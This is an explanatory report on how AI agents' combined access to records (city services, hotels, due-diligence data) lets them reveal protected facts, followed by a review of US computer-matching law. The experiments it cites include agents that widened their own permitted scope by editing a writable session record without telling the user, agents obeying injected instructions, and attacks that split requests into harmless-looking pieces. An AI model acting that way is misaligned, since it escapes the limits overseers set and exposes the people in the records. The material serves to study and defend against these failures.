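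The assistant could start a reset for any account, and it did so for people who had no right to the accounts they named. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots, like human support staff, are vulnerable to persuasion. Meta, however, maintains in its letter that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended". If Meta is right, training the model to be more suspicious would have been the wrong fix. The missing address comparison belonged in ordinary software, which would refuse a mismatch regardless of how the request was worded.

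Only one company's authority was involved, so the incident is evidence about confused deputies and not about accumulation. One badly guarded permission was enough.

### An experiment with hotel records

Baig and colleagues tested whether a tool's design can prevent an agent from using the wrong part of its authority. They studied tenant isolation, which means keeping separate the records of different customers, in this case hotels, that share a database. Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, the company that operates the system, so they had an interest in its design looking good, but they report several results that count against it.

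The researchers ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In each, the agent worked for a user who was entitled to see three hotels' records but whose current task concerned only one. Some trials included an ordinary-sounding request for another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison. They compared three versions of the tool and judged the results from the server's log rather than the agent's own report.

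| Version of the tool | Trials with the comparison request | Other hotel's records disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent names a hotel, and the server checks that the user is entitled to it | 41 | 26, which was every time an agent tried |
| The same, with an instruction to the agent not to retrieve other hotels' records | 33 | None |
| The agent cannot name a hotel, and the session determines which one it gets | 56 | None through the tool, 12 by another route |

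In the 26 disclosures, the server's check worked as designed. It confirmed that the user could see the other hotel's records, but it had no information about whether the task required them. In the other 15 trials of that version, which used three GPT-5.6 models, no agent tried to access those records.

The instruction worked in all 33 trials, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be up to about 10%. Models also differed widely in how often they obeyed blatant injected instructions. With the first version of the tool, Claude Opus 5 complied in none of 26 trials and the GPT-5.6 models in none of 30, while GPT-5.4 mini complied in 18 of 36 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27 of 36. An operator could therefore change the risk considerably just by switching models.

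When the tool did not let the agent name a hotel, no request for another hotel's records succeeded through it. But in 12 trials the agent got them by changing the session's record of which hotel it covered, which the test setup had left writable, and in none of those trials did it tell the user. Baig and colleagues conclude that removing the choice of hotel from the tool is enough only if the agent also cannot change its own scope. Fandaqah's working system puts the scope in a signed token, and its server rejected all seven requests in which the researchers left out, forged or altered the credentials.

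Baig and colleagues also express how far a misdirected agent can reach. If E is the set of hotels that the user may see, then

Reachable = the union of the records of every hotel in E

This has the same form as the union that describes the city agent's total access. The full design's security goal is to keep every read inside that union, and the researchers acknowledge that this does not necessarily confine the agent to the one hotel a session is about. Like Zhang and Zhang's theorem, the design would therefore let the agent combine all four silos.

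### Accumulation without confusion

Suppose the city has made every fix described so far, so that each session has only the capabilities its task needs, each gateway requires separate consent for each agent, and each log names both the caseworker and the agent. A caseworker then starts the ranking task that all four institutions approved, and the session gets four capabilities because the task needs four sources. The request is sincere and every log entry is correct, but the agent's total access during the task is as large as before.

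A confused deputy does something for a requester that the requester had no right to do. Tymshare's customer had no right to the billing file, and the clerk had no right to the clinic's calendar. In the ranking task, no single institution would find such a mismatch, because each agreed to let the agent use its records for this purpose. Capabilities ensure that the agent uses each grant for the task it belongs to, but they do not determine whether one task should have all four grants.

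The capability approach would still prevent a good deal of harm. The agent could no longer reach the clinic's records when answering the clerk's question. An instruction hidden in a tenant's letter could not get it to open them either, if it read the letter in a session with only housing access. But if it read the letter during the ranking task, the model could misuse all four capabilities. A caseworker could also start an approved ranking to look up a former partner. And if the city stored its capabilities as tokens that work for anyone who presents them, a thief could use them as the intruder in the Drift case did.

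Capabilities also control only whether the agent can open a record, not what happens to its contents afterwards. If, just after the ranking and in the same session, someone asked about visiting Ms Rivera, the agent could answer from working memory without reopening the clinic's calendar. Preventing that takes information-flow control, which restricts where information can go after a program has read it. Surapani and colleagues similarly keep one map of who delegated authority to whom and another of where information came from and where it can flow. They assign aggregation to the second map and, after reviewing 89 sources, name limits on aggregation as one of two main unsolved problems.

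Capabilities do offer one advantage against accumulation itself. A shared store of tokens makes all four available to a task without anyone deciding that the task should have them. With capabilities, someone has to write the software that puts four of them into one session, and that software could enforce a rule against doing so. But the city writes that software, so it could also remove the rule.

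## What can be learned by combining permitted records

When the city's agent ranks families, it opens only records that the four institutions have agreed to share. A caseworker can still learn something that none of those records contains. Suppose the benefits agency's records show that Ms Rivera's income halved in May. The clinic's calendar lists her for Tuesday and Friday mornings, and the school district's register shows that her son is usually absent on those days. Each record alone has many possible explanations, but together they suggest that she is too ill to work and that her son misses school to take her to treatment.

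Drawing such a conclusion is called aggregation inference. It differs from opening a forbidden record. The clinic's server would deny a request for the doctors' notes on Ms Rivera's illness, but the caseworker gets much of the same information without anyone requesting the notes, so the server's access check doesn't prevent it.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, distinguishes inference, where a single response lets someone deduce a hidden fact, from composition, where the fact emerges only from two or more responses. Ms Rivera's case is composition, which the survey considers the kind of leak that controls on individual steps address least.

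### Two permitted totals and one student's grade

Researchers studied this problem in the 1970s in statistical databases, which answer questions about groups but keep individual records confidential. In an example from InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*, the grade points of the women studying electrical engineering add up to 2.5. Anyone who knows that Baker is the only woman studying it can tell that 2.5 is her grade.

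The obvious repair is to refuse questions about small groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that a questioner can almost always get round such a rule. Suppose the database refuses any group of fewer than five, and there are 40 electrical engineering students. The questioner asks for the total for all 40 and gets 124.0, then asks for the total for the 39 men and gets 121.5. Both groups are large enough, so the database answers both questions, and the questioner subtracts:

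124.0 − 121.5 = 2.5

Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that every statistic contains some information about the records behind it, so combining enough statistics can reveal one person's data. One remedy is to add noise. If the database randomly changed each total by a few points, the subtraction would no longer reveal Baker's grade.

*Secure Databases* (1979) gives a definition of failure that also suits agents. A user starts with a set of known facts, some of which may come from outside the database, and each permitted answer enlarges it. There is also a set of facts that the user is not permitted to know. Security fails as soon as the two sets overlap:

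KNOWN ∩ UNKNOWN ≠ ∅

The definition depends on what the user can work out, regardless of which records anyone opened. It also requires someone to decide in advance what belongs in the UNKNOWN set. A university can do that for its own students' grades, but no one has done it for the conclusions the city's agent might draw from four institutions' records.

Surapani and colleagues argue that the principle applies to agents as well as databases, but that most of the remedies do not. A statistical database holds a fixed set of data and answers numerical questions about it, so its owner can audit the questions or add noise to the answers. An agent gathers different kinds of material as it works and connects them in ordinary language. The clinic could hardly add noise to Ms Rivera's appointment times and still expect useful answers about them.

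People who handle classified information call a similar problem the mosaic effect, in which unclassified pieces together reveal something classified. For example, a newspaper reports that a naval base has cancelled leave, a supplier mentions an order for three months' food, and the harbour timetable shows a berth coming free on the 9th. Together, these public facts could reveal a ship's sailing date, which may be classified. Recent work on agents has borrowed the term, citing David Pozen's 2005 article on national security and the Freedom of Information Act.

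An official who worries about the mosaic effect has a reason to withhold almost anything. An item that is harmless on its own might reveal something sensitive when combined with information someone already has, and the official cannot know what information that is.

### Tallam's question about the combined answer

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* gives a formulation of the problem for agents. An agent may read each of the sources d₁ to dⱼ, and it combines them into a result:

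f(d₁, …, dⱼ) = r

In Ms Rivera's case, the sources are her income, her appointments and her son's attendance, and r is a statement about her health. Even if the person who asked is permitted to read all three sources, they are not necessarily permitted to learn r.

Tallam, who wrote the paper, works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that may benefit if firms invest in the authorisation infrastructure the paper recommends. Tallam's main example comes from due diligence, the investigation a buyer carries out before acquiring a business. An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could materially change the valuation. An orchestrating agent splits the request into searches for financial records, legal annexes and a memo by the review committee. A retrieval agent can access the deal room, which holds the shared documents, but not the committee's restricted workspace, which holds the memo. The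 memo concerns a contingent liability, which the business will owe only if some event occurs, such as losing a lawsuit. A third agent writes the summary from whatever the retrieval agent found.

Tallam points out that each step raises a separate question of authority. The orchestrating agent may be allowed to delegate the search of the legal annexes but not the search for the memo. The retrieval agent may be allowed to read two collections separately but not to combine their contents. The analyst may be allowed a partial summary, but not one presented as complete when an important source is missing.

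Adding two details to the example produces aggregation inference. Suppose the financial records show that the business has set aside €40 million without giving a reason, and a legal annex mentions a patent claim without giving an amount. The summary combines these details, so the analyst learns that the business expects to lose about €40 million over the patent. The committee restricted its memo to keep that expectation private, but the summary reveals it even though no agent opened the memo.

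Tallam calls the general case "genuinely unsolved", partly because the function f is a neural network and nobody has a formal specification of what it will conclude. An agent may also discover sources while it works, so nobody can list them all beforehand, and the person who asked may not know which ones contributed. Another difficulty is that what an answer reveals depends on what the reader already knows, as Baker's grade illustrates. Tallam thinks system designers can still make the contributing sources open to inspection, forbid certain combinations and track which results depend on which data.

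There is some evidence that people can break a security policy by splitting requests into subtasks that look harmless individually. Tallam cites an attack that did this successfully 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

### An attacker who questions several agents

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether agents with harmless-looking tables could stop an attacker from combining their answers. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second has purchases and the third has insurance claims. The attacker learns that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and concludes that he is worried about his heart, which none of the agents has on record.

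The researchers built 119 scenarios, with both harmful and harmless combinations, and divided the tables so that no agent could supply the answer alone. An attacking agent running on the model Qwen3-32B questioned the defending agents one at a time. For each scenario, the researchers gave it the correct steps for reaching the answer. The results therefore approximate an upper bound on what leaks when the attacker plans perfectly, though a stronger model might carry out the same plan with fewer mistakes and learn more.

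In the plain reasoning defence, each defender reasoned about the question step by step using only its own table. The theory-of-mind defence had the defender also estimate what the questioner already knew and was trying to find out. In the collaborative defence, the defenders pooled their histories of questions and answers and voted on each new question, refusing it if any of them voted against. A fourth defence, self-voting, had one defender vote several times without seeing the others' histories.

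The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful combinations blocked, and the second is the share of harmless tasks that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
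| Pooled histories and a vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Plain reasoning barely worked as a defence with Qwen3-32B or Gemini. With Qwen3-32B defending, the attacker succeeded in 68.9% of the harmful cases, the same rate at which harmless tasks succeeded. With Gemini, both rates were 65.9%. These defenders seem not to have distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones. Some of the blocked cases may have been the attacker's own mistakes, because the researchers counted a case as blocked whenever the attacker failed completely.

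The paper *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (October 2026) cites the experiment as showing that such reasoning blocks only 31–39% of these reconstructions, but that range leaves out GPT-5, which did much better.

Theory of mind raised the blocking rate to at least 88.8% on every model, but defenders also refused more harmless questions. On Gemini, success on harmless tasks fell by 13 percentage points.

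Pooling helped because a defender with only its own history cannot see what information a questioner is combining. Asking the clinic's agent when a patient is due may be innocent, but it is more suspicious if the same person has just asked the housing authority's agent where that patient lives. A defender can also use the shared history to confirm that the questioner has not asked for anything else. On all three models, pooling let more harmless tasks succeed than any other defence that blocked over 80% of the harmful ones, although on GPT-5 its lead was less than one point.

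Voting seems to account for part of this. On Qwen3-32B, self-voting averaged only about one percentage point lower than pooling across the two measures. On GPT-5, defenders that had only a list of sensitive combinations and their own past questions averaged 78.0%, compared with 77.2% for pooling. With 119 scenarios, differences this small are weak evidence. Pooling is a promising defence, but the experiment does not establish that it is the best one.

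A shared history would also create a privacy problem for separate institutions. In the experiment, it included answers as well as questions, so before answering a question about Ms Rivera, the clinic's agent would see what the housing authority and the benefits agency had already disclosed about her. A log meant to stop one questioner from combining her records would therefore put many of them together where all of the institutions' agents could read them. The institutions could perhaps log only the kind of record and a coded identifier, but Patil and colleagues did not test this, and it would have given the defenders less information.

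All the stronger defences also relied on a list of sensitive combinations that the researchers supplied. The four institutions have no such list and would have to agree on one before their agents could use it.

### Leaks without an attacker

All three defending models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have directly replicated the experiment on newer ones. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test, and its revised version includes models from 2026. It studies one agent using several tools for an honest user, which is closer to the city's situation.

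In one paper's opening example, an assistant prepares an expense report for the user's manager. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It then writes in the report that the user may be looking for another job. No one attacked the assistant or asked it about the user's plans.

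Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 such cases from invented data. In each, the agent could complete the task without stating the sensitive conclusion, which could be inferred only by combining two or more sources. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. GPT-5.4 disclosed it least often, in 86.4%. Disclosure rose from 78.7% in cases that needed two sources to 93.4% in cases that needed five. These figures do not measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every case to contain a sensitive conclusion.

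Telling four of the models to include only what the task required helped only a little, lowering disclosure of the conclusion from 89.4% to 87.1%. When the models reasoned before answering, the same instruction lowered disclosure from 81.4% to 69.8%, though they also completed slightly fewer tasks. Further training of Qwen3-32B reduced task completion only from 98.8% to 97.4%, but on a separate set of cases the trained model still disclosed the conclusion 64.8% of the time, down from 78.4%.

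Dividing the work among sub-agents does not necessarily prevent such leaks. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) models a chain in which each agent sees its own private data and the previous agent's output. Traces of the first agent's data can pass from one output to the next and reach the final answer, even though no later agent sees the data itself.

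An agent can also reveal private information through the questions it asks. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that work with a company's private documents and search the web. Together, their searches may reveal what the documents contain. The city's agent could do something similar when it asks the clinic for the appointments of the 400 tenants who are behind on rent. If the clinic's staff know why the city is asking, they learn which of their patients are behind.

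### What an agent can learn from public sources

Agents can compile detailed profiles of people from public sources, where no one controls access. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents profile 30 computer science researchers who had agreed to take part. The most accurate version collected about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct. It took about 21 minutes and cost less than $3 per person. Human experts took about 18 minutes and found an average of 15.4 facts, all correct.

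In a second test, the agent found about 68 facts about each of 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds. The volunteers checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts. For one volunteer, the agent worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and likely wealth, though no single source stated any of these.

The totals overstate how much was inferred by combining records, because many of the facts appeared openly in a single source. Researchers also leave unusually large public records, and Chen and colleagues describe the first group as close to a worst case. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains six or seven false ones, and false conclusions, like true ones, can harm the person they describe.

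### Whether permitted facts can do harm together

When Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, they rated profiles pieced together from several sources as more invasive than facts inferred from a single one. Still, many people seem to have some sympathy with the objection that combining permitted facts adds only reasoning, which nobody should need permission for. Asked whether investigating public information invades someone's privacy, the same 60 people gave answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

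Baker's grade is a clear counterexample to the objection. The university permitted both totals, and together they revealed the number it had promised to protect. Combining records can also help someone do physical harm. A violent former partner who knows both Ms Rivera's address and her appointment times can wait outside her door when she leaves for the clinic. With only one of those facts, he would be missing either the place or the time. The objection is most persuasive when one person already knows all the facts legitimately, because an agent would then only save that person some thought. But in the city's case, nobody had all four sets of records before the agent did.

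The opposite objection is that almost any useful synthesis would then be suspect. People usually consult several sources because they want to know something that none of them provides alone. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) found that users who gave a language model their own data from several platforms could get better recommendations than any single platform's data allowed. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent will derive more facts that no single source contains. A ban on deriving such facts would rule out the city's list of families to call. Asking models to use their judgement has not solved this either. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2026) found that models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing.

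This objection succeeds against a ban on all new conclusions, but a rule can be narrower. *Secure Databases* defines an inference as a breach only if the user is not permitted to know the result. The city could allow its caseworkers to learn that a family needs a call this week but not that the mother is too ill to work, even though the agent can derive both from the same records. Models can sometimes follow such a distinction. In one of the cases from Qiao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B checked whether the same two records matched for a background review. GPT-5.4 reported only that they matched, while Qwen3-32B also revealed that the person had a record of custody and a court outcome.

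The distinction is harder to apply when the user asks for the sensitive conclusion itself. Qiao and colleagues did not cover such cases, because their tasks never required the conclusion. But a caseworker can infer from a family's high place on the city's list that the family is in trouble, and the agent cannot produce the list without revealing this. Someone has to decide whether caseworkers may know it, perhaps by considering why each institution collected its records. None of the four institutions has authority over a conclusion that depends on all their records, although each can decide who sees its own.

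## Computer matching law in the United States

Since 1988, federal agencies in the United States have needed approval for certain kinds of computer matching, the automated comparison of two sets of records about people, usually from different bodies. They need approval even when each agency is entitled to the records it holds. Congress wrote the rules with payrolls and welfare rolls in mind, but as in the city's case, nobody had the job of deciding whether to combine the records.

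### From the National Data Center to the 1988 Act

In the mid-1960s, economists and officials at the federal Bureau of the Budget proposed a National Data Center to bring together statistical records scattered across agencies. They wanted better research at lower cost. Critics at congressional hearings in 1966 feared that the center's computer could also produce a file on any citizen, and the government never built the center.

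Computers made records easier to share, even though the records stayed where they were. The Privacy Act of 1974 set rules for how federal agencies handle records about individuals. In findings printed with the Act in the U.S. Code, Congress stated that computers had "greatly magnified the harm to individual privacy" that could come from collecting and using personal information. The Act generally forbids an agency to disclose someone's record without that person's written consent, but it has exceptions, including one for "routine uses" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record.

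Three years later, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare ran Project Match. It compared federal payrolls with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash benefit for poor families, to find federal employees who were receiving payments improperly. The project used records from 18 states, the District of Columbia and a few large localities, according to *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, a Congressional Research Service review (Ortiz, 2022). The government and the welfare agencies each had good reason to know whom they paid, but the comparison also searched the records of employees whom nobody suspected of anything.

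The Privacy Act did little to restrain such projects, because it regulated each agency's disclosures but had no rules for the comparison that followed. Agencies disclosed records for matching as a routine use, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the Act, accepted this. By 1988 the House Committee on Government Operations said it knew of no match that the disclosure rules had prevented. Ortiz reports that Congress also worried about weak oversight inside agencies and about people losing benefits because of inaccurate information. Nobody knew how much matching took place, partly because no law defined the term. In 1986 GAO, Congress's audit office, asked agencies how they decided which matches to run and found little documentation.

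OMB first tried to govern computer matching through guidance. In 1979 it told agencies to weigh costs and benefits before a match and to report their plans to Congress. In 1982 it replaced those reports with a published notice and excluded comparisons that did not involve a "substantial" number of records. Congress then passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act.

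### Which comparisons count

The 1988 Act regulates some computer comparisons of records, known as "matching programs". A comparison qualifies if it involves the types of records specified in the Act and has one of the listed purposes.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers computerized comparisons of records from at least two automated federal systems of records, or from one federal system and the files of a state or local government. A system of records is a group of records that a federal agency controls and from which it retrieves information by a person's name or identifying number. The purpose of the comparison must be to decide whether someone is eligible for a federal benefit, to check that people in a benefit program comply with its rules, or to recover overpayments and debts. The benefit must be cash or in-kind assistance to individuals. The Act also covers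 comparisons of federal personnel or payroll records, but lists no purpose for them.

Whether a comparison of records counts as a matching program can depend on its purpose. In an example from OMB's 1989 guidance, the Department of Education and the Department of Veterans Affairs compare their lists of student borrowers and education-benefit recipients to keep addresses up to date. This is not a matching program, but it would be if they compared the same lists to find people who were receiving money improperly.

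### How two agencies get a match approved

The Social Security Administration pays Supplemental Security Income to people with little money who are elderly, blind or disabled. Some recipients own savings bonds they have not reported, and the Treasury has records of who owns them. The two agencies must sign a written agreement before they can compare their records.

The agreement must state the purpose of the match and the legal authority for it. The 1988 Act does not itself authorize matches, so the agencies must find that authority in another law. They must also justify the match, estimate the savings, list every data element they will use, and give the approximate number of records and the start and end dates. In the bond match, the data elements include a bond's issue date and current redemption value.

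The agreement must also specify when the receiving agency will return or destroy the records. It must prohibit that agency from copying the records or passing them on, even internally, unless a law requires this or the match cannot work without it. The head of GAO may inspect the receiving agency's records to check compliance. The supplying agency must stop providing records if it has reason to believe that the receiving agency is breaking the agreement.

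Each agency then submits the agreement to its own Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, sits on the board but may not chair it. The board must normally see a cost-benefit analysis showing that the match is likely to save more than it costs. It can waive the analysis, and a match that a statute specifically requires does not need one for its first approval. If the board refuses, either agency can appeal to the director of OMB, who can approve the match after finding it lawful, likely to be cost-effective and in the public interest.

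The agencies must also tell OMB and two congressional committees about a new match and publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before the match starts. Anyone can request a copy of the agreement. Ortiz calculates that the review periods put at least 60 days between the boards' approval and the first comparison.

An agreement lasts at most 18 months. During the last three months, the board can extend it by up to a year without a new review if the match will not change and both agencies certify that they have complied with it. A 2019 law on improper payments lets agreements for matches that prevent such payments last up to three years, with an extension of up to three more.

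The last set of rules protects the person whose records matched. Suppose a comparison finds $9,000 in an account under Ms Rivera's Social Security number. The benefits agency may not cut her payments on that basis alone. It must first verify the amount, whether she can use the money herself, and when she had it. The account might hold her mother's savings, with Ms Rivera named on it so she can pay the bills. The agency must then send her its findings and give her time to contest them, usually 30 days unless the program has its own deadline.

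Congress loosened the first of these steps in 1990. A board can now waive independent verification if the information consists only of a person's identity and the benefits the other agency paid, and the board has a high degree of confidence in its accuracy. The House committee still insisted that there was "no general presumption that information obtained from a computer is necessarily correct".

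### Permission to compare

Under the access rules in the city's case, an agent that may read two sets of records may also compare them. Under the 1988 Act, the comparison needs separate permission. The Treasury is entitled to its bond records and the Social Security Administration to its benefit rolls, and the Privacy Act may even allow one to disclose records to the other, but they still need a written agreement to compare them. That agreement covers only the purpose, data and period it specifies.

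The agreement also gives both sides information that the city's four officials lacked. If the Act had applied to the clinic, the form its managers approved would have named the other records and the purpose of combining them, and any later change would have required a new review.

This works best for two agencies at a time. An agency can receive records under many agreements, and the Social Security Administration had 34 in force in September 2013. Its board must review all of them every year, so it has a complete list, which nobody has in the city's case. But the Act directs the board only to check whether each program is lawful, justified and worth its cost, not to consider what the agency could learn from all 34 together. The limits on reuse provide some protection, since the agency cannot freely add records from one match to another.

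Congress was also responding to a long-standing fear of a central file. The Act states that nothing in it authorises a "national data bank" that combines different agencies' records, or the direct linking of their computer systems. This is not a ban, because another law could authorise either.

### What matching saves and what it gets wrong

Matching can find far more improper payments than an office could find by hand. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (2014) cites a congressional committee chairman's statement that, from 1997 to 2009, comparisons with prison records helped identify more than 720,000 inmates who were improperly receiving benefits. New York saved an average of $62 million a year by comparing its benefit rolls with those of other states and with federal databases. In an older estimate, reported in Route Fifty's *GAO* (2000), a Social Security official said that matching the Supplemental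 Security Income rolls against records from a dozen agencies and 4,000 jails saved about $675 million a year.

Matching can also spare people from having to prove facts that the government already knows. The Department of Education has used military records to find students who lost a parent in Iraq or Afghanistan and may be entitled to more aid. The Federal Communications Commission used state food-assistance and Medicaid records to verify that applicants qualified for a broadband subsidy. Refusing to combine records in cases like these would also harm people, because some would never claim the money.

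The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Annual Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Report* for 2025 gives benefit-cost ratios for seven of the 18 programs it lists. The savings-bond match returns $1.98 for each dollar spent, a program that provides tax information to benefits agencies returns $6.24, and the match that sets Medicare premiums according to income returns $45,583. The last figure is probably so high because the law ties these premiums to tax records, so the benefits include money that the government could hardly collect without the match.

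The analyses behind such figures have often been weak. In 2013, GAO examined 82 agreements at seven agencies. The boards had approved all of them, but only 68 had a cost-benefit analysis. GAO checked whether these analyses covered staff costs, computer costs, future improper payments avoided and past payments recovered. Only two covered all four, and 33 omitted recovered payments. One analysis at the Department of Agriculture estimated neither costs nor benefits.

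False matches are the more serious problem for the people concerned. Suppose a computer checks a million recipients, of whom 2,000 are receiving money improperly. If it finds all 2,000 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, about 1,000 innocent people will be flagged, a third of everyone on the list. Alabama used Social Security records to confirm the citizenship of children applying for health coverage. A policy analyst whom GAO cites said that in the program's first year the state wrongly identified more than 1,000 children, who would have lost out if nobody had verified the results. The example supports the Act's verification rule, but the rule helps only if agencies follow it. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (1991) found that many states had not complied with the verification and 30-day notice rules, though more than half had implemented them by June 1990.

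The boards have rarely refused a match. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) identified 447 agreements at 14 agencies and reviewed 277 in depth. *US government report says data matching controls largely ignored*, a summary of its findings, reports that GAO found no case of a board rejecting a new match or permanently cancelling an existing one. In 2025, the Treasury's board approved 2 new agreements, 56 renewals and 4 re-establishments, and disapproved none. The department reported no alleged violations.

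A board may approve every proposal because it is a rubber stamp, or because weak proposals fail before they reach it. Lawyers and privacy officers review a draft first, and both agencies have to agree on its terms. Agreements expire after 18 months, yet Social Security officials told GAO that one took about a year on average. Officials at six of the seven agencies said that the Act's requirements and lengthy reviews discouraged matching. The Act therefore probably prevents more matches than the boards' records show, but delay discourages useful matches as readily as harmful ones.

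The Treasury's report includes at least one clear case of an expiry date working. The Department of Veterans Affairs had an agreement to use Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that checks people and organisations before the government pays them. This agreement was meant to cover potential activities outside an existing one, but nobody used it in nearly three years, and the department let it lapse in October 2025. Perhaps the board should have asked for a more definite purpose at the start, but the unused permission did end, unlike the school district's token, which still worked months after its pilot.

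### Matches that the Act does not cover

The exemptions have grown since 1988. They now include:

- statistics without personal identifiers, and research that nobody uses to make decisions about individuals;
- evidence-gathering by a criminal law enforcement agency against named people, once an investigation has begun;
- many tax matches, including those for tax administration and for intercepting refunds;
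- foreign counterintelligence, and background checks for security clearances;
- routine administrative matches about federal personnel, and matches within one agency's own records, unless the purpose is to take adverse action against federal personnel;
- certain Social Security matches about prisoners, since 1999;
- matches by the Department of Health and Human Services to find fraud, waste and abuse, since 2010;
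- matches for certain savings accounts for disabled people, since 2014;
- matches by inspectors general for audits, investigations and other reviews, since 2016.

The exemption for inspectors general responded to complaints about the process for approving matching agreements. In 2013, officials in inspector general offices at four agencies told GAO that they were reluctant to seek agreements because approval could take from six months to several years. Some also feared that managers on a Data Integrity Board would learn of an investigation into their own agency. POGO's *Data Matching Barriers Prevent Inspectors General from Reaching Full Potential* argued for the exemption from outside government. But an official in the inspector general's office at Veterans Affairs thought the process was manageable if investigators planned a project properly.

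The exemption removes the need for the boards' approval and also the rules on verification and notice, which apply only to matching programs. A person whose name comes up in an inspector general's comparison therefore has to rely on other laws for a chance to respond. The Treasury's annual report also omits these matches. Ortiz notes that little is known about the amount of exempt matching that agencies do, and that no central body collects the figures.

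The exemption for an agency's own records may matter most for the accumulation of access. Under OMB's guidance, an agency can compare its own systems and use the results to act against members of the public without following the Act, as long as those people are not federal personnel. An agent with access to ten systems inside one department would need no matching agreement to do this, but one with access to one system in each of two departments might. The Privacy Act separately allows an agency's employees to see records they need for their duties, an exception central to the later litigation over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE).

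GAO reads the Act's definition as also excluding comparisons between federal records and commercial data, so an agency can check its files against a data broker's without a matching agreement.

### When an agent asks about one person

The Act does not cover the city's agent as it stands, because none of the agent's four silos is a federal system of records. Federal funding for the housing authority would not change that by itself, since the definition depends on which agency controls the records. But if the benefits agency obtained some of its income figures from a federal agency under a matching agreement, the Act's limits on redisclosure might prevent it from giving those figures to the city.

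Suppose the Social Security Administration also lets the agent look up benefit payments. A caseworker asks which families to call first, and the agent uses the payments in its ranking. This is probably still not a matching program, because a telephone call is not a federal benefit. The caseworker then asks whether Ms Rivera qualifies for an emergency rent payment under a federally funded program. The agent compares the income she reported to the city with the Social Security record. This comparison has one of the listed purposes, although the agent, the records and the session are the same. To comply, the agency would have to notice the change mid-conversation.

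It is uncertain whether this single lookup is a matching program. The statute covers "any computerized comparison" and sets no minimum number of records. It requires a comparison of two federal systems, or of a federal system "with non-Federal records", and Ms Rivera's entry in the city's files seems to fit the second description. The plural "records" probably does not exclude a single entry, because plural words in a federal statute normally include the singular. The Senate committee that considered the bill also said it would apply to checks on specific individuals.

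OMB's 1989 guidance includes an example close to the agent's lookup. A state employee queries a federal system using details that an applicant provided and the state keeps in automated form, then uses the result to decide eligibility. OMB treats this as a computerised comparison under the Act. It reaches the same conclusion when the applicant gives the details orally, since the state will probably record them. On that reasoning, it should make no difference that a caseworker typed Ms Rivera's answers into a chat, at least if the city keeps them.

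On the other hand, an earlier version of the bill expressly named "front-end eligibility verification programs", meaning checks on an applicant before approval, and the version Congress passed does not. The Act's procedures also suit a planned exercise better than a question that arises in conversation. An agreement must state roughly how many records the agencies will match and when the work will finish, which nobody would naturally do for one lookup.

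GAO found that three of the seven agencies it studied applied the Act only to comparisons of whole systems, while another three thought it also covered individual queries. The Treasury had no matching agreements for Do Not Pay at the time because officials believed a service limited to queries did not need them. They planned to obtain agreements when they added comparisons of many records at once, and the department's 2025 report lists several. GAO recommended that OMB settle whether the Act covers individual queries. In 2017 OMB replied that its guidance was sufficient, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

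Judging from the statute's words and OMB's own example, the reading that includes single lookups seems stronger. The Act does not apply to manual comparisons, so a caseworker who opened both records in separate windows and compared them by eye might need no agreement. Using an agent for this ordinary office work makes the comparison computerised, so under this reading it can become a matching program even though no one learns a fact they could not already have found.

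If a single query counts as a matching program or part of one, so does each of a million queries. If a single query does not count, whether a million do may depend on how they came about. Suppose an official tells the agent to check everyone on a state's caseload overnight, and it sends a million lookups one after another. The official has made one decision with one purpose, and the result is the same as comparing two complete files. Under OMB's 2013 guidance, the Act covers comparisons of a "subset" of a system of records, and in its 1989 guidance OMB warns agencies against arrangements that deliberately avoid the Act. An agency would have difficulty arguing that the Act did not apply because the agent sent the names separately.

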